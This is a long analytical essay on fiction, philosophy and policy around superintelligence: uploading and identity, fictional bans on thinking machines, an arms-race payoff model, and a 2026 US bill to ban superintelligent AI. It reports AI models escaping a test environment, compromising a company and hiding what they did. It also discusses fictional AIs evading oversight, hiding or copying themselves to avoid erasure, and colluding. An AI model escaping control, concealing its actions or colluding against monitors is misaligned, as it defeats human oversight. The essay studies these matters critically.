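The forum post treats the novel as roughly the most optimistic coherent picture of a world with many competing powers and no friendly superintelligence strong enough to set permanent limits. That view may be too gloomy, because competition doesn't have to go unchecked. Governments already forbid many profitable things, and a society that saw Economics 2.0 coming might tax it or keep some territory out of its reach, though societies in the novel mostly notice it too late.

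### Is it still the same person?

Amber's legal troubles in *Accelerando* raise the old philosophical problem of personal identity. She uploads a copy of herself to a starship about the size of a drink can, while the original stays behind, marries, has a son, Sirhan, and goes bankrupt. When the copy returns 28 years later, Sirhan sues her for child support, although she has never met him or married his father. The law holds copies liable for one another's debts to stop people from escaping bankruptcy by temporarily killing themselves.

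Both Ambers have an equal claim to be the girl who existed before the copying, but they can't both be identical to her, because they are two people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used such cases to argue that psychological connection, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. By this he meant the memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits that link a person at one time to a person at another, either directly or through a chain of overlapping stages. A perfect copy has all these links to the original, so Parfit thought that being copied and destroyed was about as good as ordinary survival.

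Parfit also imagined a range of operations. At one end, surgeons replace a few of your cells and change a few memories. At the other, they replace everything, and the person who wakes up has Greta Garbo's body and mind. Each operation differs only slightly from the next, so it is hard to believe that at some exact point you die and she begins. He concluded that in the middle of the range there is no further fact about whether the person is you once you know what has changed.

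The philosopher Bernard Williams, who put more weight on the body, had described a case that suggests the opposite in *The Self and the Future* (1970). Someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that they will first wipe your memories, then change your character, and then give you another person's memories. None of these changes seems to be a reason to stop being afraid. Williams took this to suggest that you would still be there to suffer, whatever had happened to your psychology. He conceded that people tend to draw the opposite conclusion when much the same events are described as two people swapping bodies.

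The two views rank the routes to posthumanity differently. For Parfit, a faithful upload preserves what matters, while an ascension that leaves little except memories preserves much less. If Williams is right that you go where your body goes, an upload that destroys your brain kills you, but you could survive enormous mental changes if they happened in the same living brain. Moravec's surgeon, who replaces a brain one layer at a time, is a hard case for Williams because it is difficult to say when the body stops being yours.

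Neither view guarantees that you will like what you become. Suppose each upgrade leaves 95% of your values unchanged, and you are happy with every one. After 14 upgrades you would have less than half of your original values, and after 50 about 8%. The result might have horrified your original self.

Parfit thought it could be reasonable to care less about a future self with whom you have few direct connections. He also described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Knowing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. Somebody about to become posthuman might want similar protection, but the person they entrusted with it would have to be able to refuse a superintelligence.

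Vinge thought that a mind with fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live indefinitely it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could then have for the person it had once been.

### Bostrom's defence of becoming posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argued that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people alive today to become posthuman. He counted as posthuman anyone whose health, intellect or emotional life far exceeded what a human can now reach. A person who stayed fit for 500 years would qualify even if their intellect had not improved.

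The second claim doesn't follow from the first. In Bostrom's example, Joe Bloggs may agree that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than his. It still wouldn't be good for Bloggs to turn into Haydn, because he would lose all his memories, goals and personality, and there might be no Bloggs left to benefit.

Bostrom thought becoming posthuman could be different, because a person could keep much of what Bloggs would lose. He considered the case for survival strongest under seven conditions:

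- The changes add to old capacities without sacrificing any.
- They happen gradually.
- The person chooses each step freely and competently.
- The old capacities remain usable.
- Memories and many basic desires survive.
- So do many relationships.
- The change makes sense as part of the person's life story.

Bostrom didn't think all seven were necessary, and compared the change to growing up. You have far greater mental abilities than you had as a baby, remember nothing of that time and want very different things. A standard of identity strict enough to rule out becoming posthuman would also rule out growing up, which nobody considers a misfortune. He added that if people normally developed into posthumans, we would pity anyone who didn't.

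The comparison shows that a large change need not be a loss. But a baby has no career, marriage or settled convictions to lose, and it grows up among adults who have already been through the process, whereas nobody has yet become a machine mind. The last step of the argument could also be used to defend harmful changes, because people would probably regard almost any change as healthy if everyone had always gone through it.

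The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar answered Bostrom and Kurzweil in *Humanity's End* (2010). He argued that some experiences and ways of life are valuable for one kind of being but not for another. Posthumans might have pleasures far beyond ours, but in his view that doesn't give humans a good reason to give up what matters in a human life. Bostrom had already considered a similar objection, that a clover gains nothing by becoming a rhododendron. He replied that people, unlike plants, can want to become something they are not.

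Agar also thought uploading was a bad bet. If computers can't be conscious, a person who uploads dies and leaves behind a program that talks like them. If computers can be conscious, the person gains a great deal, but by then medicine will probably offer a long and healthy life to anyone who declines to upload. The argument seems persuasive for a healthy person but much less so for a dying one, who has little to lose.

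Pearce would agree with Agar about the risk. He calls digital computers zombies and sees no sign of progress towards conscious ones. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best argument on the other side in 1995. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would go on sincerely describing vivid colours and pains. If their consciousness were fading, they would be completely wrong about their own experience despite thinking rationally, which Chalmers found very hard to believe. Many philosophers are persuaded, but no experiment can settle the question as long as both possibilities predict the same behaviour.

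### Danger without an enemy

Bostrom set aside risks, costs and effects on society to ask whether a posthuman life would be good for the person living it. This is a fair way to divide the subject, but most of what goes wrong in *Accelerando* involves what he left out. Economics 2.0 breaks several of his conditions. It replaces old capacities instead of adding to them, and people can hardly choose it freely if refusing means poverty. Marszalski quotes an earlier essay in which Bostrom warned that competition might leave "no niche for mental architectures of a human kind", and that humour, love, games and art might disappear with them.

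Inequality could cause harm even if every posthuman meant well. If each improvement makes the next one easier, the first people to enhance themselves, who are likely to be the richest, will pull away from everyone else. They could then write the laws for people who can't follow the arguments. Francis Fukuyama feared that equal rights would not survive once people no longer shared a common nature. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) lists him among the opponents of altering human nature, but simply assumes that humans and posthumans would have the same moral status.

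The usual remedies for rogue software don't suit former humans either. Switching one off might be murder, and restoring an earlier version of someone whose values have drifted would erase the current person, who may not want that. Values can also drift through upgrades that people asked for, without any accident or act of aggression.

In this version of the future, it can be hard to tell whether humanity has died out. Late in *Accelerando*, a bulletin puts the human population of the solar system at either six billion or sixty billion, depending on whether you count the posthumans' copies and the simulations of dead people that the Vile Offspring are running.

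## Bans, limits and guardian minds: how fictional societies respond

Most fictional societies that fear machine minds try to protect themselves with laws. Some ban any machine that thinks like a person, while others tolerate such machines until one tries to make itself more intelligent. A few societies rely on a friendly superintelligence instead, sometimes while publicly outlawing superintelligence.

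### Two bans in fiction

In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad destroyed thinking machines about ten thousand years before the story. A religious commandment has since forbidden making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. People called Mentats do the calculating, and starship navigators take a drug called spice to foresee safe routes. Spice comes from only one planet, so the ban has left civilisation dependent on whoever controls that planet.

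One of Herbert's characters explains the reason for the ban. People once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only allowed other people with machines to enslave them. (Prequels by Herbert's son later turned the crusade into a war against machine rulers.) A total ban suits this danger fairly well because it takes machines away from tyrants too. It lasts because every major power shares the religion. Even so, in a later novel, engineers on the planet Ix work on a machine to replace the navigators, since anyone who had one could travel without spice.

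The rule in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is narrower. In this report's terms, it permits AGI but forbids seed AI. An international force called the Turing police enforces it. One character explains that an AI can work and earn money, but the police will wipe it the moment it starts looking for ways to make itself smarter. When the police arrest the hero, a hacker named Case, they accuse him of conspiring to augment an AI.

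In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the Turing police fail to contain the AI Wintermute because it can hire people. Wintermute can't remove its own restrictions, so it recruits a team, including Case, to break into its owners' home and get the password that will free it. When officers arrest Case, Wintermute kills them with nearby machines it controls. The police are also up against a human plan, because a member of the family that owns Wintermute had wanted it to seek its freedom.

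### The law after the TITANs

Players of *Eclipse Phase* can choose to be an AGI, so they need to know where their character is legal. The Alexandrian, a role-playing game blog, pieced together the law from several of the game's books. According to the core rulebook, most people blame the war on rogue seed AIs. Many habitats therefore ban any AI that can improve itself without limits, including the ordinary AGIs that were common before the war, while others regulate them heavily.

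| Where | What happens to an ordinary AGI |
|---|---|
| Jovian Republic | The authorities erase it; anyone who helped it may face execution for treason |
| Lunar-Lagrange Alliance | Most communities banish it or put it in cold storage, and fine its makers |
| Planetary Consortium | About a quarter of member states ban it; elsewhere it is property and can never be a citizen |
| Morningstar Constellation | About a tenth of member states ban it; a very few grant it citizenship |
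| Conservative independents | It is a citizen, but officials monitor its communications and may scan or alter its mind |
| Titanian Commonwealth | It becomes a full citizen after long testing |
| Autonomists | No special rules |

The game's books never spell out the Morningstar policy, which the blogger inferred from adventure plots and past incidents. In Extropia, a free-market habitat, AGIs even preside over many of the private courts.

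### One category for two kinds of mind

The rulebook adds that many people consider AGIs and the TITANs "one and the same". This is unfair to the AGIs, which had no part in the war. It is also wrong about the war's causes, which were military programming and an alien virus, and banning an AGI that does clerical work on the Moon addresses neither.

People have a reason for lumping AGIs and seed AIs together, though. An AGI is a mind made of code, and it may be able to program, so it could perhaps turn itself into a seed AI. Its neighbours might not notice until too late, and a single failure could lead to another such war.

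The conservative independents try to get around this by monitoring AGIs for self-improvement instead of banning them outright. Suppose they have a million AGIs, 100 of which have secretly begun to improve themselves, and a scan that identifies both dangerous and harmless AGIs correctly 99% of the time. The scan would catch 99 of the 100 but also flag 9,999 harmless AGIs, so officials would forcibly alter about a hundred harmless minds for every dangerous one. It would also miss one dangerous AGI, which may be enough to cause a disaster.

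Numbers like these help explain why frightened people prefer a total ban, but AGIs can evade a ban too. The blog describes AGI characters who resort to smuggling and "darkcasts", illegal transmissions of a mind from place to place. An AGI that faces erasure has good reason to hide, copy itself and acquire money, however harmless its goals. A ban therefore creates the drives that Omohundro expected of dangerous machines, and it pushes AGIs into hiding, where nobody can scan them.

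The rules the blog lists also apply only to minds that began as software. A digitised human with the right skills could try to rewrite itself too, and the argument from caution applies equally to that case.

### Guardian minds

The setting overview in Eclipse Phase calls efforts to restrict dangerous technology "doomed to fail" and says hope lies in the maturity of the species. But most player characters work for Firewall, a secret group that spends much of its time keeping dangerous technology away from people. To prevent another TITAN war, Firewall also depends on the Prometheans, superintelligences built to care about transhumanity, although the survivors of the last war outlawed machines of that kind.

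If only a superintelligence can stop another, people need a friendly one as a guardian. It has to exist in time and be strong enough to win, but the Prometheans did not save Earth. Humans also have to know that it is friendly. Firewall's agents can check whether a tip from the Prometheans was accurate, but that doesn't show that the Prometheans are friendly, because a guardian with other plans would also give accurate tips.

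Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* shows that a guardian can do harm even when it works. An ancient device called Countermeasure stops the Blight, a malign Power, by expanding the region of space in which advanced machines don't function. This traps the Blight's fleet, but it also engulfs a vast number of innocent civilisations.

Yudkowsky proposed a guardian as real policy in *The Plan to Singularity*. But such a guardian has to watch everyone, because anyone might be building a rival, and it needs the power to stop them. The TITANs began with a similar job. A guardian also gives each government a reason to build its own before somebody else's takes charge, which is the race a ban is supposed to prevent.

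### Vinge's argument against bans

Vinge thought such a race was unstoppable. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he recalled the stories about laws against building "a machine in the form of the mind of man". He argued that because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Progress would continue, he thought, even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it.

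He used the same reasoning against milder limits. He thought rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. His argument would also apply to *Eclipse Phase*'s limited AGIs.

The weak point is the fear that a superintelligence would be deadly, because a government that expects it to kill everyone has little reason to want to be first. Suppose your country and another are deciding whether to build one. Each country scores 0 if neither builds, 10 for winning the race, −10 for losing it and −100 for a catastrophe that destroys both. If either builds, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and if both build, each is equally likely to win. The table gives your country's average score.

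| | The other country holds back | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −28 |
| You build | −12 | −20 |

You do best to hold back if the other country holds back, and to join the race if it builds. So fear can sustain a ban, but only while each side believes the other is keeping to it. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, building alone scores 4.5 and you do better to build whatever the other country does, so Vinge's argument works as he intended. With these made-up scores, building becomes the better choice in both cases once the risk falls below about 9%.

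Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the risk is. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Somebody who believes this will build superintelligence. Daniel Castro, who heads a technology think tank, applies Vinge's point to China, which he says is unlikely to stop if the United States does. His comment appears in RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026), a hostile opinion piece.

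If both sides are afraid, they need a way to check on each other. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on basic inspections, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants a deal that is "enforceable, verifiable". The 1972 treaty against biological weapons supports their case. It provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

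Inspectors would probably start with computing hardware. Training a model with 10^25 operations takes 10,000 chips about a month if each performs 400 trillion operations a second. Few companies can make such chips, and a building full of them is hard to hide. But if better algorithms cut the work to a tenth, 1,000 chips would be enough, and the site would be much easier to overlook. The approach also assumes that a dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware, as today's models do, but Yudkowsky once imagined a singularity starting from a Mac Plus.

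### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill for a real-world ban on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in Congress on 23 September. Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, has proposed similar legislation in the UK. An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, called only for study of the problem, but it covered something close to a seed AI. Legisletter's *S. 2938* notes that the bill's evaluators would have to consider systems that might "self-modify to circumvent human control".

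The sponsors point to recent accidents. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists several, including OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to their assignment, and that they tried to hide what they were doing. Such incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of their current models, but weaker evidence on whether a superintelligence could ever be safe, which is the key question for a permanent ban.

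The definition of superintelligence changed between the announcement and the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, first defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks. An AI that matches humans is an AGI, so this definition treated AGI as superintelligence, a mistake people also make in *Eclipse Phase*. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of the later press release, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. A system also counts as superintelligent if it could destroy or disempower humanity, regardless of how well it performs other tasks.

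Even the narrower wording is hard to apply to models that can prove famous theorems but misread clocks, because the result depends on how one divides thinking into domains. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, objects that nobody has a technical, scientific or legal test for superintelligence. He would rather enforce existing laws against fraud and hacking. That approach works for crimes that courts can punish afterwards, but not for a disaster that destroys the courts themselves.

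The bill's list of warning signs matters more in practice. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of these traits.

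| Fictional rule | What it forbids | Nearest counterpart in the US proposals |
|---|---|---|
| *Dune* | A machine that thinks like a human | The first summary's "match or exceed" |
| *Neuromancer* | An AI that makes itself smarter | The trait of modifying its own functions |
| *Eclipse Phase* | An AI that might become a seed | Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence |

The bill would separately pause work on all systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), this pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

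Reason's main objection is that the list already covers AI in everyday use. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so by their own account the bill would outlaw products that the leading companies sell now. This reading of the text seems right. Supporters might well accept that result, since they want those companies to stop, but then "superintelligence ban" is a misleading name for the bill.

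Some of the bill's support comes from inside the industry. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also backs the bill. Others who take the risk seriously don't support it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called a permanent, unilateral ban too broad, though he found parts of the bill defensible, and Steinhauser praised the sponsors but wanted something more measured. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would begin regardless.

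Fortune thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports that it is still in committee.

### A ban on recursive self-improvement

In early November, a day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" banning only this should be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. This is Gibson's rule, and in principle it is fairer and less burdensome than the larger ban, because it would allow a very capable AI as long as nobody used it to build a better one.

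A ban has to define what it forbids, but according to Reason, the September bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A ban on AI that rewrites itself would miss most of what companies do, because their agents work on a successor instead. A ban on anything that greatly accelerates AI research could cover an ordinary coding assistant. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes recursive self-improvement as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". Under that definition, a company might be able to comply by having one employee approve each new design, even if the employee didn't understand it.

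## How the needs of a story shape the danger it shows

If people in a story outlaw thinking machines after a disaster, some of them must have survived to enforce the law. Novelists also need survivors because the plot would end too soon if a superintelligence killed everyone in an afternoon. Authors include some features of a fictional disaster because they think them likely and others because the plot requires them, and readers can't always tell which.

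Vernor Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose link to a computer gives it far more than a chimpanzee's intelligence. When Vinge proposed a sequel about a human with superhuman intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell turned it down because he thought nobody could write such a story, according to Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025). The blog calls his reason silly. Campbell had published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed, and science writers describe the senses of animals whose experience they can't share.

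Campbell's better point was that authors struggle to write about minds cleverer than their own. An author can write about a rocket by saying only what it does, but to write about such a mind, they have to say what it decides. If they could work that out unaided, the mind wouldn't be so much cleverer than theirs. They can spend a month on a plan that the character thinks of in a second, but this produces only a fast mind, which Vinge calls weakly superhuman. A novelist could also give a character the moves of a chess program, which would be truly superhuman even though the novelist couldn't explain them, but no such program exists for taking over a planet.

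Even a writer who could portray a superintelligence might have no human story left to tell once it arrived. Vinge said writers felt this as an "opaque wall" across the future. His *Technological Singularity*, an abridged version of his 1993 essay with comments from 2003, says that one can now sort space adventures by how their authors deal with superhuman machines. He admits that writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that such machines are possible or keeping them at a safe distance from the plot.

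### Four ways to save the plot

Vinge's own best-known trick was to change the laws of physics. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, what machines can do depends on how far they are from the centre of the galaxy. In the Slow Zone, which includes Earth, nothing travels faster than light and no machine can become superhuman. Further out is the Beyond, with faster-than-light ships and much better computers, and outside that is the Transcend, where the Powers live. According to a Kirkus review of his collected stories, Vinge learned to "turn extrapolations sideways" and so invented the zones while writing an earlier story, "The Blabber". The zones separate people from superintelligence by distance instead of time. Technology still leads to superintelligence, but only for those who travel far enough out, so everyone else can go on having adventures.

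The novel begins with much the kind of disaster Vinge expected in reality. Human researchers at the lower edge of the Transcend open an ancient archive, follow its instructions and wake the Blight, which overruns whole civilisations and turns their people into its instruments. But much of the action takes place near the bottom of the Beyond, on a planet of doglike creatures with medieval technology, and the Blight has to send a fleet there. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017) praises the "thrilling adventure" and describes feeling twelve years old again while reading it. The adventure is possible because the Blight weakens as it approaches the planet. This also means that people's safety depends on where they live, and that readers on Earth live in one of the safe places. Vinge didn't think the real Earth was safe in this way, and a year after the novel came out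 he forecast the end of the human era.

According to SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Eclipse Phase*, the game's war with the superintelligent TITANs ended only when the machines escaped to the stars, taking millions of forcibly uploaded human minds with them. A game needs this kind of ending because the TITANs wouldn't be very frightening if humans had beaten them, and the players would have little to do if the TITANs were still in charge. The rules give the TITANs no statistics for the same reason. Robert Heinlein solved a similar problem in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), in which a friendly, self-aware computer called Mike helps the Moon win its independence and then falls silent, leaving an ordinary machine behind. Heinlein therefore didn't have to describe a free Moon with Mike still running much of it, which would have been a very different society.

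The TITANs' departure is odd as a forecast. A machine that wants resources has reason to use up the Earth before going elsewhere. It also has reason not to leave people behind, since they have built one superintelligence and might build a rival. A superintelligence might still leave for reasons of its own, but the game needs one that is hostile enough to kill or abduct most of humanity and then loses interest before it finishes. The game also gives people a second chance to be careful, which a real catastrophe might not.

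David Pulver's role-playing game *Transhuman Space* (2002) leaves out superintelligence. It takes place in 2100, in a solar system full of uploads, talking animals and self-aware programs. SF Encyclopedia's *Transhuman Space* says the setting has explicitly had no singularity, on the assumption that a truly superior AI is too hard to build for one to be likely. The designers' notes on two of the later books don't discuss superintelligence, so it is unclear whether Pulver believed this or just wanted a future that people could play in.

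The choice made the game harder to get into. Phil Masters, who wrote a guide to the setting, reports in *Designer's Notes for Transhuman Space* (2006) that players kept saying they admired the game but felt lost in it and couldn't see any hooks for adventures. He thought there were plenty, but that they were harder to find than in a game about killing monsters, because people in 2100 disagree about who counts as a monster. One of his examples is the "free meme", a program that lives as a parasite on computers run by other AIs. Its intelligence is two points below the human average. Most people consider it a nuisance or a deadly menace, and will delete it without hesitation.

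The game's authorities have no superior mind to fear, so they worry about the number of AIs. Pulver's *Designer's Notes* for a book on the outer planets (2003) explains that a "xox" is a copy of a sapient program, and that governments on Earth fear a "non-human population explosion". According to the game writer William Stoddard, in Black Gate's *A High-Tech Sandbox*, most societies in the setting require AIs to obey the law and forbid them to copy themselves, and the "xoxhunters" who delete illegal copies are the heroes of popular dramas. The fear is reasonable, because a program of merely human intelligence whose copies doubled in number every day would outnumber today's human population in 33 days, if it could find enough computers.

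In the fourth solution, the machine has a flaw that the heroes can exploit. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Changeling" (1967), a space probe destroys anything imperfect. Captain Kirk points out that it has mistaken him for its creator, so it is imperfect too, and it destroys itself. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a military computer stops short of nuclear war after it plays noughts and crosses repeatedly and learns that some games have no winner. These endings are satisfying because the humans find the one thing that a much more powerful machine has overlooked. They also suggest that a clever person can think of a way to stop a dangerous AI at the last minute.

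In *Do You Believe in the Singularity?*, Hampson suggests that writers might as well treat people after the singularity as aliens, since they will be just as hard to understand. This avoids Campbell's objection, because readers will accept an alien whose motives remain obscure. But fictional aliens are usually limited beings who send ships and envoys, and some of them lose.

### Good-story bias

All these solutions leave people alive, and usually give them something to fight or outwit. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom suggested that this might affect how likely different disasters seem to us. If people judge which futures are realistic partly by films and novels, they will overestimate the chance of anything that makes a good story, because it feels familiar. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nobody to take its place.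 He wrote that this may be much more probable than heroes repelling an army of robots, but that it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a sudden extinction is nine times as likely as a long war against machines, but that writers are 50 times as likely to choose a given war for a plot as a given extinction. Fiction would then contain 50 wars for every nine extinctions, and a reader who treated it as a representative sample would think wars made up about 85% of such disasters, when the true figure is 10%. To correct the estimate, the reader would need to know how strongly writers favor wars, and nobody knows that.

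Even Vinge's examples seem to reflect the needs of drama. To illustrate a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman control arrives in a few hundred hours, he cited Greg Bear's story "Blood Music". For a "soft takeoff" lasting decades, he cited Moravec's non-fiction book *Robot*. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but novelists seem unlikely to prefer a singularity that takes decades.

Bostrom concluded that we should raise our credence in boring possibilities and lower it in exciting ones, which would shift probability towards the disasters that are hardest to sell as stories. This seems right. He also thought this might raise the probability of existential disaster as a whole. That argument is weaker, because a future in which nothing terrible happens also makes a boring story, so its probability should rise too.

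For Bostrom, "boring" meant an ending too abrupt to have a plot, but *Governing Boring Apocalypses* uses the word for catastrophes that grow out of many social and natural processes, some of which would not look like a global risk on their own. A gradual loss of control to AI systems that each do a useful job would be boring in this second sense, because it takes too long for a film and has no enemy to fight.

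### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky objected more broadly in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that correcting for good-story bias isn't enough, because a story is the wrong kind of thing to use as a forecast. A forecaster can say "I don't know" and spread the probability over several outcomes, while a novelist has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%.

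Each choice makes the whole story less likely. If a plot depends on 20 independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1%. Readers don't notice this because they refer to all the assumptions together by the story's title.

Yudkowsky thought stories about AI mislead people mainly before they weigh any evidence. He called the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition", meaning that it is as specific as one choice out of 2^100, a number with 31 digits. Evidence worth 98 bits would cut that to four possibilities, and two more bits would pick out one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to justify considering this possibility, and a person who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step. The question also leads people to think about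 armies and who will win, rather than about how many different kinds of mind someone could build.

Yudkowsky didn't think viewers believed the films. He wrote that viewers treated them like history, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen again here. He caught himself doing the same. Someone had argued that Vinge must think little of links between brains and computers, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was defending the abilities of someone who did not exist. He concluded that he could say at most that Vinge had decided to write Tunç that way, perhaps for reasons unconnected with any forecast.

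This warning is fair, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's 1998 list of ways that superintelligences might spare humanity, which came largely from novels. But it rules out less than it seems to. *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* is no evidence of how often wish-granting computers take over the universe, yet its point about harmless rules and powerful machines holds without Lawrence, his computer and the rest of the plot. A reader can take the invented events out of any novel in this way and keep whatever is left, though nothing is left of the TITANs' departure.

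### One AI called Sable

Yudkowsky later wrote a cautionary tale of his own. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and tells a story about an AI called Sable to show how this might happen. No other AI in the story is as smart as Sable, and the book's website gives two reasons for this in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*

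The first reason is that it's realistic. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human champion at Go, was almost alone in its class when it appeared, and so was ChatGPT. Competitors may have been close behind, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a small difference can matter enormously. In their example of a nuclear chain reaction, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 130 after a hundred generations if each produces 0.98 new ones on average, but grow to more than 7,000 if each produces 1.02. Similarly, humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans built a technological civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that AI has yet to cross a threshold like this, and that one AI will cross it first.

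The second reason for having only one AI is that it's "easier to write". A story about several AIs would be full of factions and internal politics, which they thought would distract readers. They accept that many companies might improve their AIs at the same pace, but they don't think this would change the later part of the story much, because a group of AIs could carry out a plan against humanity as well as one could. The AIs would coordinate and leave nothing for humans, unless one of them already cared about us.

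The chain reaction supports only half of the first claim. It shows that a system just above a threshold behaves very differently from one just below it, but not that the leader stays alone. A rival whose neutrons each produced 1.01 new ones would also explode, taking about twice as long to reach any given size. In a bomb, the difference is a tiny fraction of a second. With AI it might be months, and whether that is long enough for the leader to win depends on how fast it improves after crossing the threshold. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Anthropic and Google both had public chatbots by the following March. A four-month lead like that would be decisive in a takeoff that lasted a week but would hardly matter in one that lasted ten years.

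The claim that numbers don't matter also applies only to the later stages of the story, and several AIs of similar strength could keep the story from reaching them. One might report another to its makers, or try something and fail while people could still respond. Companies could use one AI to check another's work. This might not work, since AIs with similar training could share the same faults or cooperate in secret, but it would change what people should do in the meantime.

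The exception for an AI that cares about us could also be important. If each of ten AIs had an independent 5% chance of caring about humans, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did, and it might bargain for our survival. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that 5% is far too high with current methods, and that the chances wouldn't be independent. They may be right on both points, but then the case for extinction depends on how hard it is to make an AI care, and the story of Sable adds no evidence about that.

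The website's explanation is still what Yudkowsky asked for in 2007, because readers can learn from it which choices came from a forecast and which from the needs of the story. But in this case both favored the same choices. When the realistic version is also the easy one to write, it is hard even for the writers to know how much the ease influenced their sense of what was realistic.

Cautionary tales by people who worry about AI don't have to spare anyone, since their purpose is to frighten readers into preventing the events. Wood (2024), in *Dateline*, calls his scenario "self-unfulfilling". It takes place on New Year's Day 2036, when no humans have a future, so he has an AI remember what happened. This avoids the usual bias towards survival but introduces a bias towards disaster, because a warning has to end badly. The ending therefore reflects the author's purpose and isn't evidence of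 how likely disaster is.

### Greg Egan's objections

The Australian novelist Greg Egan argues against the seed AI picture in his story *Crystal Nights* (2008). Daniel Cliff, a billionaire who owns an extremely fast processor, tries to hire Julie Dehghani, the best AI researcher of her generation. She tells him the processor won't help, because AI research is "a maze, not a highway", and speed alone doesn't get you through a maze. Cliff says he wrote a program to solve mazes when he was twelve. She answers that such programs work on small mazes, and that in half a day she could design a maze that would defeat his program, even on the new processor.

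Cliff wants to win what he calls a race between "Godhood and enslavement", and says that if he doesn't, someone worse will. Dehghani asks how the mere existence of his project would stop that person, which is a good question for anyone who uses this argument. Cliff has an answer, since he thinks whoever wins will be unstoppable, but his argument then depends on that belief, and he offers no evidence for it.

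She turns him down mainly because he plans to evolve minds instead of designing them, and evolution works through failure and death. He goes ahead with somebody else. The creatures, called Phites, start out crab-like, and he selects the cleverest by wiping out the rest. In one scene he erases ten million and leaves a few thousand to repopulate their world. Later he causes famines to force them to think harder. He sees himself as a just creator who is unfortunately not omnipotent. In the end the Phites "find a third way", as one of the reviews in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) puts it, instead of worshipping him or taking the revenge that readers of *Frankenstein* would expect.

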